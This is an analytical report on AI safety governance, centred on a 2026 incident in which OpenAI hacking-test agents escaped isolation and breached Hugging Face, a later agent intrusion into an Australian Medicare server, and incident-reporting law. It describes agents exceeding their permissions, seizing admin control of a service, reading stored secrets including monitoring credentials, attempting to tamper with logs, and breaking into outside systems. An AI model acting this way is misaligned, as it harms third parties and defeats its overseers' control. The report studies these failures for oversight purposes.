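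Small improvements can add up to a large one that is never reviewed. If a company exempts any improvement under 25% from safety review, five successive improvements of 20% all pass without one, although together they make the model about 2.5 times as capable (1.2⁵). Comparing each new model with the last one that went through a full review would trigger a new review after the second improvement, when the total gain reaches 44%.

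People can also believe that a release has been approved when it has not. In the GPT-4 Turbo dispute, one executive passed on what the lawyers had supposedly decided. In the case of the three GPT-4 enhancements, the directors were told of approvals that the safety board had not given. A release system that requires the reviewers' own sign-off would prevent both problems, but it would not have helped in India if Microsoft could switch on the model without OpenAI.

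Some safety frameworks let a company relax its requirements in response to competition. OpenAI's 2025 framework says the company may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The argument for the clause is that restraint by one company may achieve little, which is also the reason Anthropic gave for loosening its promise to pause. However, the company that wants to release the model also decides whether the conditions are met, probably in a hurry. If several companies adopted such clauses, one careless release could lower standards at all of them.

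### What followed for the people involved

According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, the India test was one of the red flags that led OpenAI's board to dismiss Altman in 2023. He was back within days. Several people who objected to OpenAI's safety practices left. Jan Leike, who co-led a team working on the risks of advanced AI, resigned days after the GPT-4o launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Campbell left in 2024 after OpenAI disbanded her team. Under cross-examination, she conceded that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's company.

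Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize OpenAI, although he risked losing shares worth about $1.7 million. OpenAI later said that it had never taken back such shares and would release former employees from these agreements. Until then, the people who knew most about a rushed review had a strong financial reason to keep quiet.

After GPT-4o, Held promised more time but did not say how many days. When testers complained the following April that they had only days with o3, outsiders had no agreed minimum to compare that with.

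## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of 2026: early warnings and a late stop

In July 2026, during an OpenAI safety test of how well its models could hack, AI agents left their isolated environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. More than six weeks earlier, OpenAI staff had noticed agents breaking their restrictions. Two weeks before the breach, the people on call investigated an alert and advised that the test could continue.

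### From the first sign to the full report

Around May 26, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using an unauthorized message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI disclosed this in a technical report on August 26 but did not explain what the team did next.

On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted the company to unusual activity in its research network. On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and found that agents were using the message board and moving through the network. The staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

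Late on July 4, heavy use by the agents brought down the internal service that hosted the message board. The next day, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the service. The responders took it offline, revoked the agents' access and rebuilt it. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7, and agents were back on the internet by the early hours of July 8. The agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and July 13.

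Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, then disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its own data. By the time OpenAI realized its models were responsible, Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

On July 19, a new alert led OpenAI's responders to begin stopping the tests. The next day they asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials they had found, and learned that it had already revoked them because the attackers had used them. This was how OpenAI discovered its role, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which recounts a talk the company gave in August. OpenAI told the public on July 21.

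### How long each stage took

The technical report gives exact times for many events, so outsiders can estimate most of the stages of decision latency.

| Stage | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | April 20: first known file that agents left on the internal service | About May 26: a team notices disallowed activity | About 36 days |
| Recognition | About May 26 | July 19, 12:03 UTC: the alert that led to a stop | About 54 days |
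| Investigation, escalation and deliberation | July 19, 12:03 | July 19, 17:37: responders begin stopping the tests | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Execution | July 19, 17:37 | July 20: OpenAI has blocked all new launches of the test | At most about 30 hours |

Detection and recognition took 90 of the roughly 91 days. Counting from April is harsh, because a single stray file would have meant little at the time, but counting from late May still gives about 55 days. Execution also took longer if it includes stopping the model that drove most of the intrusion, an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The company stopped all training and use of that model on July 25 and found one more version from the same family still running on July 29.

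The table leaves out the decision of June 27 because it did not lead to a stop. People received an alert, investigated it and reached a conclusion, apparently without waiting for a senior body. This was 14 days before the breach. Another team had noticed the activity in late May, 46 days before the breach, and responders opened an incident on July 5, a little over five days before it.

The response on July 19 was quick for a company, but the agents were faster. According to the technical report, at 14:43, less than three hours after the alert, they were using stolen access to read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for the company's monitoring tool. A stop within an hour of the alert would have come before the agents read these secrets. By The Decoder's account, the agents carried out about 17,600 actions in two and a half days during the Hugging Face intrusion,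 or almost 300 an hour.

### Why the on-call staff let the test continue

OpenAI had delegated authority in practice, since the on-call staff's advice settled the matter on June 27. On July 19, responders began stopping the same kind of test within hours. The technical report doesn't make clear whether the June staff could have ordered a stop or only recommended one, but nothing in it suggests that they wanted a stop and could not get one.

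The staff knew where the activity came from, which may have reassured them. ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so activity that would look like a break-in elsewhere could seem a normal part of the test. But the staff had also found agents communicating and moving through a network meant to isolate them, so the alert was real and its cause should have been worrying.

OpenAI says the June staff answered the question of whether the run had to stop. That question was narrower than why isolated agents were cooperating or whether anyone had seen them do so before, and it made continuing the default. OpenAI has since acknowledged that such behavior does not fit neatly into its categories for safety and security incidents, and it is now writing rules on which behavior requires escalation. In June, apparently no rule required staff to stop the test or call in alignment researchers.

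OpenAI has not published what a stop would have cost. The interruption of July 5–7 suggests a price of about two days of hacking tests. The breach was later one reason for a two-week pause in part of OpenAI's training. If a day of each is worth the same, the rule for stopping without asking gives a break-even chance of

2 ÷ (14 + 2) = 12.5%

so a stop would have paid off if the staff saw at least a one-in-eight chance that the activity would lead to such a breach. If a day of paused training costs ten times as much as a day of paused testing, the figure falls to 2 ÷ (140 + 2), or about 1.4%. Neither calculation includes the harm to Hugging Face. Both assume that stopping the test would have prevented the breach.

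Stopping the hacking tests on June 27 probably would not have prevented the breach by itself. OpenAI did pause the tests on July 5, after finding a much more serious problem. Responders fixed the weaknesses they knew about, but after the tests restarted, the agents found new ones and the breach still happened. A stop on June 27 followed by a similar repair might have delayed it by only a few days. To prevent it, OpenAI would probably have had to use the time to learn that agents had been getting around their restrictions since May, and then either redesign the test or keep it off.

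Different people held the information needed to reach that conclusion. The team from late May had seen the message board and the internet access, and the on-call staff saw the board a month later. Yet the leaders responsible for the July 5 response did not know the board existed or understand why communication between agents mattered, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Rebuilding the service erased the board's messages, which OpenAI calls a side effect.

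OpenAI also did not run automated monitors on the agents' written reasoning during these tests, although it did so for many training runs and most internal coding work. It had deliberately switched off some safeguards to find out what the models could do without them.

### What the published reports leave out

OpenAI has not said who was on call on June 27, how senior they were, how long they deliberated or whether anyone reviewed their advice. Nor has it said who approved the restart on July 7. It is also unclear when OpenAI's chief executive, its Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee first heard of the earlier signs. In its first public disclosure, made after the breach was over, OpenAI (2026) stated that it was regularly briefing the committee on new controls.

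OpenAI wrote in its technical report that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in a post published the same day that they "should" have. It also acknowledged in the post that weaknesses in escalating early warnings contributed to the incident. OpenAI was still reviewing how its staff had worked in the weeks before the breach.

Outsiders have examined the agents much more closely than they have examined the people in charge of them. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) drew on six days at OpenAI's offices and more than a thousand unedited transcripts. It focused on July 7–13 and did not cover the earlier training incidents, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned remedies. OpenAI could also redact nonpublic information. The public account of the June 27 decision therefore depends on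 OpenAI's own statements.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* argues that such voluntary investigations left important questions unanswered because their scope was limited. California officials said the incident fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting. Legal action may reveal more. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported in August that Alabama's attorney general had issued a subpoena and that other states had asked OpenAI to preserve documents.

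### Alerts within 30 minutes

OpenAI's most important change for decision latency is to make pausing the default response to the most severe alerts. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a 30-minute target for alerts and says that the most severe ones page safety, security and research teams at any hour. If these teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. In June, the default was to continue the test unless someone saw a need to stop it.

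The two half-hours add up to about an hour, but that hour starts only when a monitor detects something, so it does not limit how long activity can go undetected. At the pace of the Hugging Face intrusion, agents could still carry out almost 300 actions in that hour. OpenAI is working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers the page, and eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems.

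The rule also depends on what counts as a "false positive". In June, staff had correctly identified the source of the activity. If the term means that no agent crossed a security boundary, the rule would have required a pause, provided the alert received the highest rating. If staff can dismiss an alert once they know which test caused it, they could make the same choice again.

OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That would have been early enough for pausing within the hour to make a difference. But the company made this estimate after the event, and during its investigation it tuned its monitoring to recognize the kinds of behavior involved. Monitoring also takes a lot of computing power, roughly 20% of what the monitored models use to run.

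### New rules for incidents

OpenAI is also centralizing its response to misbehaving models. The plan sets severity levels, names the teams that must respond and specifies who may pause a run, isolate a system, notify outsiders or approve a restart. The rule on restarts addresses a gap on July 7, when no one person was responsible for approving the restart. If someone had been, the responders would at least have known whom to convince that the tests were safe. OpenAI is building tools to halt every test of a given type at once.

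In September, OpenAI began introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). This could help with the problem seen in late May, when important information that one team had seen did not reach the people who later needed it. In October, however, outside testers reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents.

### The two-week pause and the delay to Astra

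OpenAI's two-week pause applied to reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model earns rewards for completing tasks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time the company had paused parts of AI development over safety. OpenAI used the time to secure its research systems, extend its monitoring and move staff to safety work. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until August 28.

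The slowdown was due partly to the breach and partly to concern about GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities. Astra had no part in the breach, and OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". A White House official said the company had voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay the model's release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

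According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the large run restarted after new safety and security requirements were in place. Two days before the restart, the technical report described the rules on escalation and decision rights as unfinished. OpenAI therefore seems to have restarted the run on the condition of better technical protection and monitoring rather than a finished procedure for deciding when to stop.

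A month later, OpenAI proposed a stricter default in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, arguing that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. Under such a rule, an unexplained incident could hold up a run without anyone ordering a stop. But OpenAI was still developing the framework and did not yet expect the documents to be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

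### OpenAI's reading and the UN panel's

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". It blames a rare combination of circumstances, including agents that kept attempting tasks that may have been impossible, and its own weak response to early signs. It wants safeguards that work as fast as the agents and better training to keep models within their instructions.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations General Assembly panel of 40 independent experts, agrees with much of this but finds the incident harder to put right. Its September 2026 brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, draws on the two companies' disclosures, the outside investigation and wider research. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the panel says the immediate lesson is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity and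 that safeguards are falling behind capabilities. But it warns that the problem is "not only a question of speed", and is more worried that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do.

The disagreement that matters for decision latency is whether alarms will keep working. A 30-minute response is valuable if monitors can detect the problem. If agents learn how the monitors work and plan around them, detection could take months again, however quickly people respond to alerts. OpenAI found that the agents' attempts to tamper with records had not affected the logs its monitors use, so the incident does not show that this has happened. The panel does not estimate how likely it is, and offers options from fields such as aviation and nuclear power instead of recommendations. It also notes that no single organization sees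 enough incidents to spot every pattern. Here, OpenAI needed information from Hugging Face to understand what its own agents had done.

### Whether a faster board would have mattered

Even if the board had met every day in June, it would probably have let the test continue, because nobody is known to have told it that anything was wrong. The board also was not the bottleneck on July 19, when responders acted within six hours. Faster meetings would have shortened stages that took up very little of the 91 days.

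A safety committee might have done more between July 5 and July 7. OpenAI knew by then that agents had taken control of an internal service, and the tests were already off, so waiting another day or two would have caused little disruption. A committee that had to approve the restart could have asked whether agents had broken their restrictions before, which would have given someone a reason to look for the observations from May and June. This would have helped only if the committee understood why those observations mattered, which the on-call staff in June apparently did not.

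The board's committee could also have acted months earlier by requiring OpenAI to monitor its internal tests as closely as its products, or to pause any test in which an agent reached the internet without permission. The committee could have taken a whole quarter to adopt such a rule. If the rule had been in force by May 26, OpenAI would have paused the relevant runs 46 days before the breach.

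## Deadlines for telling governments, and the Australian Medicare breach

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI searched its records for other organizations that its agents had broken into. In August 2026 it found that an agent had entered a server of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, in June. OpenAI took 29 days to tell the Australian government, and officials took nine more days to tell the prime minister's office. No law clearly set a deadline for OpenAI's notice, and under the laws that come closest, OpenAI would have notified authorities in California, New York or Brussels.

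### From the breach to the announcement

The agent ran on an experimental model that OpenAI used only internally, without its full safeguards. OpenAI had asked it to research how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. The agent had trouble finding the answer and discovered a way to run commands on the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service (Gibson, *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, 2026). It retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, but no individual patient records. Deputy prime minister Richard Marles called the information "not particularly sensitive" (Fortune, *'Expressed my disappointment'*, 2026).

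The table uses Australian dates. In California, the breach happened on June 18, and OpenAI had recorded it by August 11.

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent enters the Medicare service | 0 |
| August 12 | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
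| September 11 | Agency staff read the email | 84 |
| September 14 | They start checking the weakness, and repairs are underway | 87 |
| September 15 | They confirm it and tell the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency | 88 |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office and the national cyber and AI safety bodies have heard | 92 |
| September 22 | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details | 95 |
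| September 24 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach | 97 |

Most of these dates come from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The dates when Services Australia contacted the directorate and OpenAI come from The Guardian's reporting, as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026).

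More than half of the 97 days passed before OpenAI noticed anything. A reporting deadline could have shortened only the next 29 days, because such deadlines start when a company discovers an incident. Those days still mattered because OpenAI knew of a working way into a government server and had not told the people who could close it. Anyone else who found the weakness could have used it. Services Australia was making repairs within four days of receiving the email, so a notice in mid-August would probably have made the server safer almost a month earlier.

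### Why OpenAI waited

OpenAI apologized on September 28 in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew to Sydney to explain the delay to a parliamentary inquiry on October 6. Kwon said the company had "wanted to understand more of the facts" before speaking to the organizations affected, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). It had since learned to inform them even when it had only partial information. OpenAI's review covered billions of agent runs, and by October the company had told more than 100 organizations worldwide about incidents.

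OpenAI took an extra month to make the notice more complete, but it was still incomplete and inaccurate. In the September 10 email, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. By the end of the month, it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. A security team needs to know about stolen credentials quickly so that it can replace them.

Albanese announced the breach after a phone call with Altman and said the company had taken "way too long" to tell the government, and that the way it had done so was also unacceptable. Marles had met Altman earlier in September, while acting as prime minister, and said Altman had not mentioned the breach. It isn't publicly known whether Altman knew about it by then.

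Albanese also ordered an inquiry into whether prosecutors could charge OpenAI and why Australia's security agencies had not detected the breach. At the hearing, Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. That complicates the case for punishing the company, since OpenAI could have kept quiet and perhaps escaped notice.

Voluntary disclosure by other companies was no more predictable. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the same inquiry that his company would have notified the government "within a matter of days or sooner". Anthropic had found no such breach in Australia, so this claim was untested. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Google waited nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini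 model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

### Two weeks inside the Australian government

OpenAI sent its email to an address that Services Australia keeps for security tip-offs from the public, where researchers normally report software flaws. It was a poor way to tell a government that someone had already broken in. OpenAI also called the matter a "security vulnerability", which gave staff little reason to treat it as anything else.

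The email arrived at 2:42 a.m. on a Thursday. Staff checked the mailbox once a day and read the message on Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours later. After the weekend, the agency's security chief, Garrett McDonald, told other technology executives about "a potential vulnerability". The team confirmed the flaw on Tuesday with help from its penetration testers, who attack the agency's systems to find weaknesses.

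That was a reasonable pace for a software flaw. But OpenAI had offered a briefing in its first email, and 12 days passed before Services Australia contacted the company for details. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for the agency, said the government was not confident it knew what the agent had done until officials held a technical briefing with OpenAI on September 22. The messages also show that staffers worried OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready.

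The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led a review of the response. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government had well-designed procedures for malicious attacks, but officials could not rely on them to identify a new kind of incident. Because officials were unsure how new this one was, they did not consider its wider implications early.

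OpenAI's on-call staff had the same difficulty in June, when they let the hacking test continue. In both cases, technical staff answered the immediate question and had no rule requiring them to call someone senior when an AI agent acted on its own. Auditors had also given Services Australia a more general warning in June 2024, when they rated its arrangements for managing cyber incidents only "partly effective", according to GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024).

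The slow escalation probably did little harm to the Medicare service, because repairs began before the prime minister's office knew. It could have mattered more to other agencies, because OpenAI's agents had reached data on at least five federal and state websites, and only a central body was well placed to ask which agencies had the same problem.

### What the laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, both take effect at the start of 2027 and set a 72-hour reporting deadline. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, specifies deadlines in days.

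| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as an incident | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights, or from loss of control of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | Essentially the same | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; infringement of fundamental rights. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
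| When the clock starts | The developer discovers the incident | The developer learns of the incident | The developer learns that its model was involved |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Who receives the report | The Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, the police or another suitable authority | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
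| What the recipient can do | Pass the report to other agencies and publish yearly summaries, but not order a stop | Assess developers and publish yearly reports | Demand information, test the model, and restrict or recall it |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 defines "catastrophic" narrowly. The term covers events such as an AI-assisted biological attack or a cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight, but only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. According to Fischer and Presta, no known case of an agent breaking out has clearly met the states' definition.

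The EU has much stronger enforcement powers, including the power to test models itself (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention hacking. The Commission has said that cybersecurity breaches count, but only in non-binding guidelines.

No US federal law clearly requires an AI company to report that its agents have broken into someone else's computers. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorization, but intent is hard to prove when an agent acted on its own. Federal law also hasn't displaced the state rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a House draft in June that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, but at the end of November Fischer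 and Presta still described US reporting requirements as resting largely on the states.

The California penalty is small for companies of this size. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day on reviewing old agent runs, so the maximum fine of $1 million for one late report equals about two days of that work. If a company thinks an incident it hides has a 5% chance of being discovered, the expected fine is 5% of $1 million, or $50,000. Admitting the breach could easily cost more than that in legal fees and lost customers. However, a discovered cover-up would also damage the company's reputation, which may deter it more than the fine.

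### Applying the rules to the Medicare breach

Under SB 53, OpenAI probably had nothing to report. The agent injured nobody, and it got around an Australian agency's controls, not OpenAI's. California officials had already decided that the Hugging Face breach, which was more serious, fell below their threshold. The RAISE Act was not yet in force, and its definition is similar, so the result would probably have been the same.

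The EU rules would probably not have applied either, because the model was not on the market, the victim was outside Europe, and the breach caused none of the harms that the Act lists.

If all three sets of rules had covered the breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by August 14 in New York, August 16 in the EU (under the code's deadline for cybersecurity breaches) and August 26 in California, counting from August 11. All three dates are at least two weeks before the actual notice. However, none of the reports would have gone to Services Australia. Officials in Sacramento, Albany or Brussels would have had to realize that the Australians didn't know, and then tell them.

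A law meant to protect victims therefore needs a duty to tell them. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now notifies affected parties immediately, and OpenAI and Anthropic said they would welcome mandatory reporting.

### A dangerous capability in an unreleased model

These rules are even less useful when nothing has gone wrong yet. Suppose a company's testers find that an unreleased model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. The model has hurt nobody and has never left the company.

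Under SB 53 this is not an incident, because the law's definition requires either actual harm or a model that deceives its developer. The New York deadline would not apply for the same reason. California also has a slower channel, which requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. A finding made just after one summary could take three months to reach the office.

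In the EU, the company might never have to tell anyone. The AI Act's reporting duties begin when a company places a model on the market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI had never sold the main model behind the Hugging Face breach. It reported the incident to the AI Office anyway, but lawyers disagree about whether the Act applied, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

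The gap comes from treating AI models as products. Product law can reasonably wait until someone sells a product, because a faulty toaster that never leaves the factory can't hurt a customer. But an AI agent with internet access can reach outsiders while its developer is still training or testing it. Internal models may also be more dangerous than public ones. The Medicare and Hugging Face agents both ran without some of the safeguards that OpenAI gives its public products, so the European rules were weakest for the models with the fewest safeguards.

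SB 53 has no such gap, because it covers powerful models whether or not the company has released them. But almost nothing counts as an incident under SB 53 until it has caused harm. The EU Act would have the same limitation even if it were extended to internal models.

Reporting a capability is harder than reporting a harm. A death or a break-in has a date and a victim, and investigators can usually agree that it happened. Whether a model has a capability is a judgment based on tests, like Anthropic's uncertain one on Mythos 5, and may remain unsettled for months. If the reporting period starts when a company concludes that a model is dangerous, the company can postpone the deadline by commissioning another test.

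Such a duty could also discourage testing, since a company that doesn't look for a capability has nothing to report. A detailed report about how a model helps someone make a virus would also be dangerous if it leaked. Lawmakers could avoid the first two problems by requiring tests at fixed points in training and counting the deadline from the end of each test, whatever the result. They could reduce the danger of leaks by asking only for the type of capability and the strength of the evidence, and leaving the details for a secure briefing.

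These difficulties are real, but a report about harm arrives too late for at least some decisions. A government that learns of a capability before any harm occurs could still ask for better security around the model or prepare hospitals and laboratories.

### What older deadlines show

Governments have set deadlines for reporting cyberattacks and leaks of personal data for years.

| Rule | Who must report | Deadline |
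|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation | The organization responsible for the personal data | 72 hours after learning of the breach; details can follow in stages |
| EU NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity | Operators of essential and important services | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72, final report within a month of that notice |
| US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule | Listed companies | Four business days after deciding that an incident is material to investors |

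All of these rules require the breached organization to report. In the Medicare case, the developer of the intruding agent knew about the breach but the victim did not, so a deadline that starts when the victim finds out would never have started. The data protection rule would not have applied anyway, because the agent is not known to have accessed personal information.

The evidence on whether short deadlines produce good reports is thin. In September 2018, four months after the 72-hour rule began, James Dipple-Johnstone, a deputy commissioner at the UK's data protection regulator, said that its breach line was getting about 500 calls a week. Roughly a third came from organizations that decided, after talking to the regulator's staff, that they did not have to report anything. Dipple-Johnstone also complained of incomplete reports. In the United States, several companies used the SEC's new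 form to report incidents that they had not found to be material. In May 2024 a senior SEC official, Erik Gerding, asked companies to put such reports under a different heading so that investors could tell which incidents were material.

Hurried and unnecessary reports do occur, but neither example shows that a longer deadline would have produced better ones. The regulator's phone line may have worked as intended, since a short conversation was enough to screen out a third of the callers. OpenAI took 29 days, and its email still got an important fact wrong.

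Compliance reporting also draws scarce cybersecurity staff away from responding to incidents, as Australia's Department of Home Affairs conceded in a review cited by the newsletter writer geomastery in *a harder target*. How much time they lose depends largely on how much the first report has to contain.

The NIS2 approach of a quick warning followed by a fuller account suits AI incidents best. A first notice about Medicare needed to include only which server the agent had entered, how and when it did so, and whom to call at OpenAI. The company probably knew most of this by mid-August. It could have sent the notice within a day and corrected it later, so Services Australia would not have had to wait for a finished investigation.

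### When the recipient cannot act

A shorter deadline brings a report to a government sooner, but officials still have to read it and act on it. Suppose an office with four analysts receives 100 reports in a month, roughly the number of organizations that OpenAI had told by October. If each report takes one analyst five working days, the office needs 100 × 5 ÷ 4 = 125 working days, or about six months, to finish them. Cutting the deadline from 72 hours to 36 would bring in a report a day and a half sooner, but it might then wait months for an analyst.

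Sorting the reports would help more, because an officer who spends ten minutes on each could pick out the few that need action that day and forward the rest. Australia's Signals Directorate, which handles cyberattacks, had people who could have done this, but Services Australia did not notify it until five days after the email arrived. A single national contact point with someone on duty at night would have removed most of that delay at little cost.

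Whether a government needs legal power as well as notice depends on what the report is about. Services Australia could repair its own server without anyone's permission, so the notice was useful even though the agency had no authority over OpenAI. If the report is that an unreleased model can help make a virus, only the company can change the model or restrict access to it. California's emergency office could pass on the warning, but SB 53 gives it no power to make the company stop.

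*Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of mandatory incident reporting and the lack of a power to make companies stop as separate gaps in British law. If Britain only made reporting mandatory, ministers could learn of a dangerous model within hours but would still have to rely on persuasion. Knowing would help, because companies have sometimes slowed down voluntarily and a minister can raise the alarm in public. Persuasion would be least effective against a company determined to continue.

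The EU has the legal power to act but has moved slowly. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to AI companies on August 24, three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers. That was nearly five weeks after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach. In October it emerged that the office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins because it considered their voluntary disclosures insufficient. A few weeks is quick for a new regulator collecting evidence for a possible fine, but far too slow to stop agents that can carry out hundreds of actions an hour.

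Australia accepted all 18 recommendations from its AI review on November 10. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that one recommendation is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", and that officials will also consider a new offense of failing to prevent AI safety incidents. The recommendations set no reporting rule or start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). The government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. Until then, Australia depends on OpenAI's promise to report immediately and Anthropic's promise to report within days.

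## The cryptography findings of late 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic warned the US government about weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, which their researchers had found while testing unreleased models. Unlike OpenAI's email to Services Australia about a past break-in, these warnings concerned harm that had not happened yet. US agencies had known about the problem for at least several weeks when they issued public guidance on two consecutive days in early December.

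Encryption standards are published mathematical methods for keeping data secret and proving who sent it. They protect bank logins, private calls, Wi-Fi networks and electrical grids, as Paoletto explains in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. Nearly everyone relies on the same few standards, so a mathematical weakness in one affects all its users at once, and no single company can repair it.

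Governments were already replacing the older standards because a powerful enough quantum computer could break them. Such a computer would use quantum physics to do some calculations far faster than an ordinary computer. The replacements, called post-quantum standards, are designed to withstand it.

### Two sets of findings

*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) separates Anthropic's published research from the discoveries that companies disclosed privately. The published research consists of four papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (December 2026) reports that one paper describes a new attack and the other three support the security of some lattice systems.

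The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of outside cryptographers, found that the attack does not break the US standards. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026), the panel said it expected the attack to improve but advised organizations to keep moving to the new standards. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that Anthropic saw no practical consequences for today's security but said the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices".

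The unpublished discoveries are weaknesses in older cryptography that is still in use. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI say these weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect the post-quantum standards.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Findings concerned |
|---|---|---|
| November 30 | Anthropic publishes its four papers, and the review group has its assessment ready by the end of the day | Published |
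| December 2 | The National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US agencies disclose that AI companies have made discoveries affecting cryptography in use | Unpublished |
| December 3 | The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) expresses confidence in its post-quantum standards and urges a faster switch | Apparently the published ones |
| December 3 | The New York Times reports that the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research | Mainly unpublished |
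| December 5 | Anthropic and OpenAI issue a joint statement | Unpublished |
| December 6 | Reuters reports that Google has paused too, and that the NSA is considering lasting restrictions | Future research |
| December 8 | The NSA denies that it is slowing technology down | Future research |

In their joint statement, published by the NSA, the agencies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes reporting that British officials confirmed there was an undisclosed problem but no immediate threat. Even so, the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply, and Google and the software group Mozilla sped up their own plans to switch.

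### What happened before the announcements

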